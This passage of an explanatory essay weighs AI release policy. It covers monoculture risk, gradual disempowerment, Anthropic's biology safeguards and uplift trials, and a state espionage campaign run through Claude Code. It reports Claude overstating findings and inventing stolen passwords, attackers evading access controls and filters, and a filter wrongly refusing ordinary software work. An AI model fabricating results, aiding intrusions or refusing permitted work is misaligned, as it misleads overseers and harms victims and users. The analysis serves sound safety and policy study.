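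Supporters of wide release also argue that restrictions would make society more fragile. If a few companies supply everybody, a single flaw or stolen model affects everyone at once, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Wide release doesn't guarantee variety, however. If a billion people use the same three chatbots, they are not much better protected from a shared fault than if governments had licensed only those three. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that wide deployment can produce a monoculture, in which one or two dominant models carry the same subtle fault everywhere. They also warn of cascading failures, for example when many AI agents in financial markets react to one another.

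*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar, but as an addition to controls on models. It compares controls on models to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to building flood defences. Controls weaken over time because training gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

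One framework traces harm from the use of an AI system to the first damage and then to the wider consequences. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the damage, or remedy the consequences. One example is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, in which institutions find that models decide faster or more cheaply than staff and hand over more and more decisions. Eventually, models make high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and nobody can check them properly. Some are much worse than the decisions a person would have made, and in the worst case people cannot take control back.

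- To avoid this, governments could keep AI out of certain high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, as they already require trials for new medicines.
- To defend against bad decisions that models still make, they could require a person's approval, have auditors examine decisions before anyone acts on them, and protect employees who report problems.
- To remedy the consequences, they could remove harmful AI systems from important posts and share reports of what went wrong.

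Suppose an office that pays disability benefits adopts a model. It could avoid harm by letting the model sort documents but not rule on claims. If it did let the model rule on claims, it could protect claimants by having a person review every refusal. If people still wrongly lost their benefits, it could restore the payments and reopen old cases. This last step only works if the office still employs people who know how to judge a claim.

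Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and have mostly helped defenders. But they also recall that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the change to AI. They accept that checking models before release might usefully give defenders more time, though they think restrictions can gain only months. Barak, who also prefers wide access in cybersecurity, is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees a model's refusals as a way to gain time for stronger defences. The practical dispute about misuse is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, because hardly anyone here objects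 to a short delay. The open question is whether anyone will use that time to protect vulnerable institutions such as hospitals.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Everything so far treats harm as something that goes wrong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could grow out of AI working as its owners intend. Their argument goes roughly like this:

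1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work, including the work of making decisions. Firms and governments that use it outcompete those that don't.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose their hold over them. A strike achieves nothing if the employer can run the business without the strikers.
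4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect workers.
6. Eventually people cannot direct resources or events in any meaningful way, and may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

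The economic argument starts from the fact that most people live on their wages. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent. If AI took over most work, households would lose their main source of income unless they owned assets or the government gave them money. Businesses would then have less reason to make what people want, because other customers, including AI-run companies, would have more to spend.

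The government might step in, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would also need its citizens less. States have depended on people for taxes, labour and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate and listen to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Culture could also come to depend less on people. An ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them, but it would no longer need living followers if AI systems could keep it going.

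None of these steps requires a model to disobey. An obedient AI told to raise a company's profits could do so by replacing staff and lobbying for looser rules, with the board's approval. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, from one in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either outcome.

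Narayanan and Kapoor want many competing suppliers so that no single failure or company dominates, which is one of the main arguments for release. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a danger because, in their account, it forces everyone to replace humans. Giving every firm the same model spreads power among firms, but each may then have to use it to replace people to keep up with the rest.

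### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep most of the control because more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI, just as factory workers moved on to running and checking machines when machines took over manual labour. Many jobs are also harder to automate than they look. A truck driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load, deals with paperwork and waits for a loading bay, and most of that work will remain after motorway driving is automated. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality and the concentration of power seriously, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

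Evidence from radiology so far supports their view. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do better. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. Thompson's figures on jobs and wages show the same pattern in the wider economy.

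This evidence is weaker than it looks because the theory predicts much the same thing at first. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on economists' simulations, in which wages grow while AI takes over part of the work and collapse only shortly before AI can do all of it. Workers become more valuable as long as something remains that only they can do. Rising wages in 2026 therefore fit both accounts. Better evidence would be whether employers still need people in jobs where AI can do every task.

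The claim that people will move into supervision also contains a tension. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when a person has to approve every decision, either that person starts approving them without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. They think audits and monitoring can keep people in charge at a lower cost. Kulveit and colleagues in effect reply that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely. If one supervisor can watch a thousand agents, people may keep a useful veto, but they will not have much bargaining power because the company needs so few of them.

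Barak objects on political grounds that a "permanent underclass" could not last in a democracy, since suffering voters would force the government to act, and fear or dislike of AI already unites American voters of both parties. This is a strong point against the purely economic version of the argument, but it assumes that democracy survives, and Barak himself worries that it might not. He imagines a government using AI tax inspectors that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign against its opponents. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that a state could stop needing its people. Barak's answer is to give courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI too, to keep watch on those in power. That is a reason for wide release, and he opposes limiting the best systems to a chosen few.

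The early steps of the argument are better supported than the last. Employers have reasons to replace expensive labour, and workers nobody needs have less leverage. The last step, that people become unable to feed themselves, is much larger, because property, pensions, votes and political anger would all have to fail to protect them in many countries at once.

### Speed, reversal and time to adapt

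The dispute over how fast AI will be adopted is mainly between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI takes forty years to spread, as electricity did, regulators can learn from a long series of small failures. If it takes five, they may be writing rules for systems that no longer matter. But slow adoption doesn't address the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual by definition. A slow change might even be harder to resist, since each year would look much like the one before.

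For organizations that rely on AI, it matters whether they could go back to working without it. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it still had the previous one, but an insurer that has closed its claims department has no department to go back to. Electrification was slow because factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, and that rebuilding also made it hard to return to steam. Skills can disappear even before a machine replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and students to stop investing in any skill they think AI will soon take over. If medical schools had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, there would now be too few of them, and hospitals would have to rely on AI whether or not it was good enough.

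A model gets harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it, even when the developer runs it on its own servers and could switch it off in a minute. If a regulator found a serious fault in a model that schedules surgery in half the country's hospitals, they would have to weigh the fault against the operations that a shutdown would cancel. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that designers make an AI system's actions reversible, which would help with single mistakes. To keep the option of withdrawing the model, institutions would also have to pay for backups such as trained staff, manual procedures and a second supplier, even though these look wasteful while the AI works well.

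Whether society will adapt in time is an open question, and past responses to serious threats have varied in speed. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that some harm may be permanent if nobody stops it early, so they recommend staged release, which gives society longer to adapt. Barak observes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and he doubts that a pause in AI development would automatically produce useful preparation. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down hospitals would probably get a quick response, but a slow loss of human influence is much more like climate change and may get a slow one.

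Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's investment in resilience underwhelming. They say the government had so far taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions on AI.

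## Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold

Some supporters of wide access, including Barak, are less sure about it when it comes to biology. Anthropic had to decide how to handle this risk in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make biological weapons. It sold the model to the public for coding, writing and research, and added a filter to block requests for help making such weapons.

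### The threshold and the measures it triggered

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds, and groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All Claude models before Opus 4 ran at ASL-2, under which Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. In the system card for Opus 4, a report on its tests, Anthropic defined the ASL-3 threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. An undergraduate science degree counted as a basic background. The ASL-4 threshold was the ability to substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be far below it.

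Anthropic measured how much a model helped people beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2023. Because this baseline was fixed, competitors' newer models could not raise it. This avoided the "boiling frog" problem, in which each release is compared only with the last and a series of small increases in risk goes unnoticed.

The policy also placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, the opposite of the rule that Brundage feared at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the stricter standard applies if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might relax the protections if further tests showed the model did not need them.

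For deployment, ASL-3 meant adding real-time classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block harmful ones. They covered a narrow class of material, mainly extended help through the many steps of making a weapon. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get past the safeguards and extract one detailed answer after another. It paid outsiders to look for these jailbreaks, ran other classifiers offline to catch what the first ones missed, and planned to retrain the real-time classifiers on variations of any attack it found.

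The security measures protected the weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without the filter. Anthropic listed more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state groups, and left protection against theft by governments to ASL-4.

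### A trial that came out close to the line

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

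The internet group scored an average of 25 ± 13 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 ± 11 percent, and the Opus 4 group 63 ± 13 percent. Uplift, the ratio of a model group's score to the internet group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53. The company's threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

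Opus 4 technically passed with an uplift of 2.53, but Anthropic decided this was too close to the line to rule out ASL-3. It was right to be cautious with groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 20 percent instead of 25, the same score from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of about 3.2. No model could have reached the upper line of 5 in this trial, because with the internet group at 25 percent, even a perfect set of plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

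Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where a score below 0.5 would have ruled the danger out and one above 0.8 would have ruled it in. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 Anthropic had set as a warning level. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the uplift trial had made at least one critical mistake.

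Anthropic called written trials a much weaker proxy for actually building a weapon, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It said it was unsure how much of a barrier hands-on skill was, and that it had funded longer studies to find out. Even so, it had published more than its rivals. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

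### What novices managed in a laboratory

The largest test of hands-on skill took place that summer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They set five harmless tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had an equipped laboratory but no instructor or written protocols.

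Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

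This is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warned against reading the result as a worst case for the best models. But the trial gave everyone a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without being noticed.

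A later analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakened the reassurance. It examined what participants had asked the models and written in their notebooks. On one task, the original coding suggested that 56 people in the model group had made the right choices at a planning stage that needed only a computer. Only 12 of them later succeeded, so poor lab technique looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 41 percent succeeded in the lab.

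The models had often given the others wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41 percent figure may be too optimistic, since people who got through the planning may also have been better than average in the laboratory. But if bad advice explains part of the null result, better models should produce more uplift even if users are no more skilful. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

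The measured effect is already much larger for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 biology novices, 47 of whom had technical backgrounds and could program. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also says that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. This matters because Anthropic's threshold includes people with science degrees.

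Results from these trials are hard to compare, even when the same company runs them. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that average scores in a 2026 virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the people with the most help. The ratio of 2.5 is almost identical to the one for Opus 4 on a different exercise a year earlier. Yet people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. For someone trying to build a weapon, the number of critical mistakes left in the plan probably matters more than the ratio of the scores.

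### Why wide use protects less in biology

Defenders are slower in biology than in software. A software company that finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, though many owners are slow to install it. Even the extraordinarily quick development of COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first well-tested vaccines that December. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and people had to agree to take them.

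Better models can speed up the first part of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that almost half of the proteins Claude Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Designing such a protein is the first step towards many drugs, which must still go through trials, be manufactured and be delivered.

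Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another defence, but gaps in it are hard to make up for. If nine in ten suppliers check their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth. Researchers from several American and British universities, quoted by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, also warn that AI can design sequences that the screening software fails to detect. Closing these gaps is up to suppliers and governments, and giving more people a capable chatbot would do little to help.

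Attackers also face slow physical work, as the laboratory trial showed, so they don't have every advantage. But fairly few people could use an advanced biology model to protect others, and they work mostly at vaccine developers, public health agencies and research laboratories. An AI company can try to identify them and give them access separately. Giving everyone else the same access would add few vaccine makers, many curious people and perhaps a few dangerous ones.

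Most customers lose very little if a model refuses to help with weapons. A law firm or a games studio will probably never notice. Blocking this one area can therefore preserve nearly all of a model's commercial value, as long as the filter stays narrow.

### When the filter blocks legitimate research

Anthropic later broadened its filter. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for the general public, and blocked almost all questions about biology. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in this area could be catastrophic.

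Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity, was one of the first people to run into the filter. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recounts that on the day of the release he asked Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of the program in another programming language. The system immediately rejected the request on safety grounds, although the task was software engineering. He had already moved several of his laboratory's programs to that language, mostly with older Claude models.

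*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users had sessions stop halfway through a task. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A researcher who moves to a model with weaker safeguards gains convenience, but the original developer can no longer see how that researcher uses AI.

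False alarms are hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 10 out of 10 million biology requests come from people planning a weapon, and that a filter catches 9 of them but also stops 1 percent of the harmless requests. It will block about 100,000 legitimate requests to stop those 9. A developer can reduce the false alarms only by distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones more precisely or by letting more of the dangerous ones through.

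In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its classifiers and retrained the classifiers, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. It defended the original decision by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

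That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure. In the long run, though, the filter hinders the people whose work could do the most good, since Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to improve the world lies in biology and medicine. Delaying a treatment harms patients just as an accident does, even though nobody can trace the harm to the filter.

### Thresholds and access in late 2026

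Anthropic no longer treats help for novices as an open question. *RSP Evaluations* reports that the company revised its policy in February 2026 to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds, and that it now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed that model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

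Anthropic had been even less sure in June, when it wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the judgment on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to develop new tests for CB-2, run more trials with people and let independent groups assess the risk. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers could find dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out. As with Opus 4, the models are improving faster than the tests meant to clear them.

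Standards of evidence also differ between companies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether Reflection's model Beam gave novices more help than the Chinese model Kimi K3 in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to give that conclusion much support. Reflection also used a rival's model as its baseline, whereas Anthropic had compared Opus 4 with the tools of 2023.

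Anthropic has responded to the blocked researchers by offering trusted access. On 9 November 2026 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing biomedical research or security work can apply for Mythos. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic developed the biology programme with the US government, and in September only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. A small foreign university may wait much longer for access than a large American drug company, even if its work is just as valuable.

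Vetting people will also matter more as models approach CB-2, because an expert working on a weapon can ask much the same questions as one working on a vaccine, while a novice asking how to make a known weapon may reveal his intent. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases from the previous nine months in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that two involved research on making dangerous viruses more potent. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attacks, but it concluded that state actors of concern were running significant dual-use research and "routinely evade our access controls". The company learned this partly because it runs the models itself and can watch for abuse, which favours hosted release. The cases are also a reason for caution about trusted access, because a state laboratory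 can present better credentials than most applicants.

A developer can therefore release a useful general model that blocks one subject, provided that the subject is fairly separate from what most customers buy and that the developer keeps control of the weights. Biology is easier to separate than most fields, though Patro's rewrite shows that the boundary is unclear. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on such a filter because they give up control of the weights. Blocking biology in one company's model also does not affect specialised biological models, which their developers often release without basic safety assessments, according to the researchers quoted by Bettelheim and Owens.

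The filter also does not protect the unfiltered version that the developer keeps. When Opus 4 came out, the main worry was an amateur with an account, so a filter was the natural defence. But if a model without safeguards can significantly help a well-resourced weapons programme, a government has reason to steal the weights, and Anthropic had designed its ASL-3 security mainly to stop groups with fewer resources than a state.

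## A commercial coding agent used for espionage

Hacking is much harder than biology to separate from customers' ordinary work. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude Code, an agent it sells to programmers, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it calls GTG-1002.

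### What the group did with Claude Code

Claude Code can write software, run it, operate other programs and keep working on a task for hours. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers broke into "a handful" of them.

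Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from surveying networks to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as surveying networks, looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that one operator with Claude had done the work of about ten people (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

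The attacks also took a lot of preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people first built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part.

Claude's errors limited what the group could do. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But programmers also dislike an agent that claims to have finished a job when it hasn't, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to fix the fault, and doing so would also make the model more useful to spies.

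One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack, and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they closed accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

### Skills that customers pay for

This case is the clearest evidence for the pessimistic view of release, because the group wanted much the same things from Claude Code as paying customers do. Programmers and spies both needed an agent that could find its way around an unfamiliar system, write and test code, and resume its work the next day. The spies relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security companies use to test their clients' defences, and wrote little malware of their own. Without the skills the spies needed, Claude Code would have been of little use to programmers.

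At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a model should immediately flag requests for help finding the user's own vulnerabilities. But a bank's security team makes that request every week, so the model would raise flags constantly, mostly on the customers who do the most to prevent break-ins. In The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks*, Vineeta Sangaraju, a researcher at the security company Black Duck, asked a more useful question, which was whether anything limits how much a model may do alone once its work looks suspicious. Such a limit would leave the model's skills intact and restrict only their unsupervised use, though some honest security testers would still run into it.

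Anthropic asked why it continues to release models that people can misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, and that its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this case. This shows that the model is valuable to a defender, but not that Anthropic had to sell it to the public, since its investigators would have had Claude anyway. The argument for public release also requires that outside defenders gain more than attackers do, which one espionage case cannot establish.

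Later evidence suggests that developers can block more of this work than they did in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, and it says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful security tasks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable had been public only since June and attackers could still use the older Opus models, as many did.

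### What security researchers doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the 2025 report. Their first complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. One consultant, quoted by The Stack, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. That helps those partners, but no one else can check Anthropic's account.

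Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said it had left out which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. The evidence for Chinese involvement was also partly private. Klein said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and that the operators kept office hours and seemed to take a Chinese holiday off, but that he could not reveal everything.

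Researchers also doubted how much the AI had added. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new. Ars Technica compared the AI to hacking tools such as Metasploit, which have been around for decades without making attacks much more severe, and questioned the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded.

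The missing evidence is a serious problem, especially because Anthropic benefits if people believe that its model is powerful and its monitoring works. The low success rate is a weaker objection. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten hackers working by hand would break into 8 of 30 targets, while one operator with Claude breaks into 4. The success rate is halved, but there are five times as many break-ins per person, and the other nine hackers can attack other targets. Attacks also don't have to be new to do harm. Graham agreed that the group had used no fundamentally new techniques, and said it had applied existing ones at scale.

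The "80 to 90 percent" figure measures how much of the work Claude did, so it can't settle any of this. It would be the same whether the group attacked ten times as many organisations as it could have without Claude or attacked the same 30 with fewer staff. The case is therefore strong evidence that commercially useful skills also help attackers, but much weaker evidence of how much extra harm Claude enabled.

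### What Anthropic could see because it ran the model

Supporters of hosted release can take the case as evidence that hosting helps developers catch and stop misuse. Graham told Congress that Anthropic could detect the group, disrupt it and share what it learned because the operators "had to use our systems". If the operators had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no developer would have had logs to examine or accounts to close, and the victims would have had to notice the intruders themselves.

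This comparison shows that hosting a model is safer than publishing its weights, but it gives little evidence about whether hosting a model is safer than not releasing it at all. If Anthropic had never sold Claude Code, it would have had no abuse of it to detect. The group might then have used a rival's model or hired more hackers, which a state can usually afford. Withholding Claude Code might therefore have spared some of the victims, but probably not all of them.

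Detection also came too late for the organisations that had already lost data. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams for longer operations. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a company's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans.

It is also odd that spies would choose a product whose maker watches for abuse. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally build its own tool, and suggested that this one wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than anything the group could run in private. If so, hosting a model lets its developer observe skilled attackers only as long as downloadable models lag well behind. As that gap closes, the attackers who most want to stay hidden will leave first,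 and the developer will see fewer attacks even if the total number has not fallen.

By 2026 some attackers were hiding their use of hosted models by stealing API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model and charge the work to its account. Anthropic reported that one political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Such activity at first appears to the developer to come from the legitimate customer. Developers also sometimes need outside help to detect misuse. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

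### Which abuses grew in 2026

Developers' reports from 2026 describe hacking that is more automated and open to many more people. Anthropic said the method it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by freely downloadable software. The activist with the stolen keys, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14. Another group, which included at least two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about fifty. A capable agent probably adds much more risk when used by people like the activist, who could hardly have hired a team of hackers, than when used by the state group of 2025, which could perhaps have managed without AI.

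In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a similar shift among attackers, from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale application" of it. Google has also reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that.

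AI accounts have become targets for theft. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Misuse has also moved closer to physical violence. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces.

More automation does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic points out that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. It also says that it chose its cases because they were notable or new, and that they "aren't typical misuse". The report can therefore show that a kind of abuse exists and what it looks like, but the number of cases in it depends partly on what Anthropic chose to include.

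### Counting detections and counting harm

A propaganda campaign can be very active and still do little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but hardly anyone seems to have read most of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate campaign that also appears to have reached fairly small audiences.

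In October, OpenAI reported a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first that OpenAI had rated Category 5 for impact, on a scale that runs from one to six in the version Anthropic uses. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. Much of the published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operation had more effect than the French network, which used a great deal of AI to little effect, but much less of its effect was due to AI. Counting each as one case of misuse would hide this difference.

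The FBI comes closer to measuring harm because it counts financial losses. Its report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related crime separately. PPC Land gives the figures as 22,364 complaints, or 2.2 percent of about a million, and $893 million in losses, or 4.3 percent of $20.9 billion.

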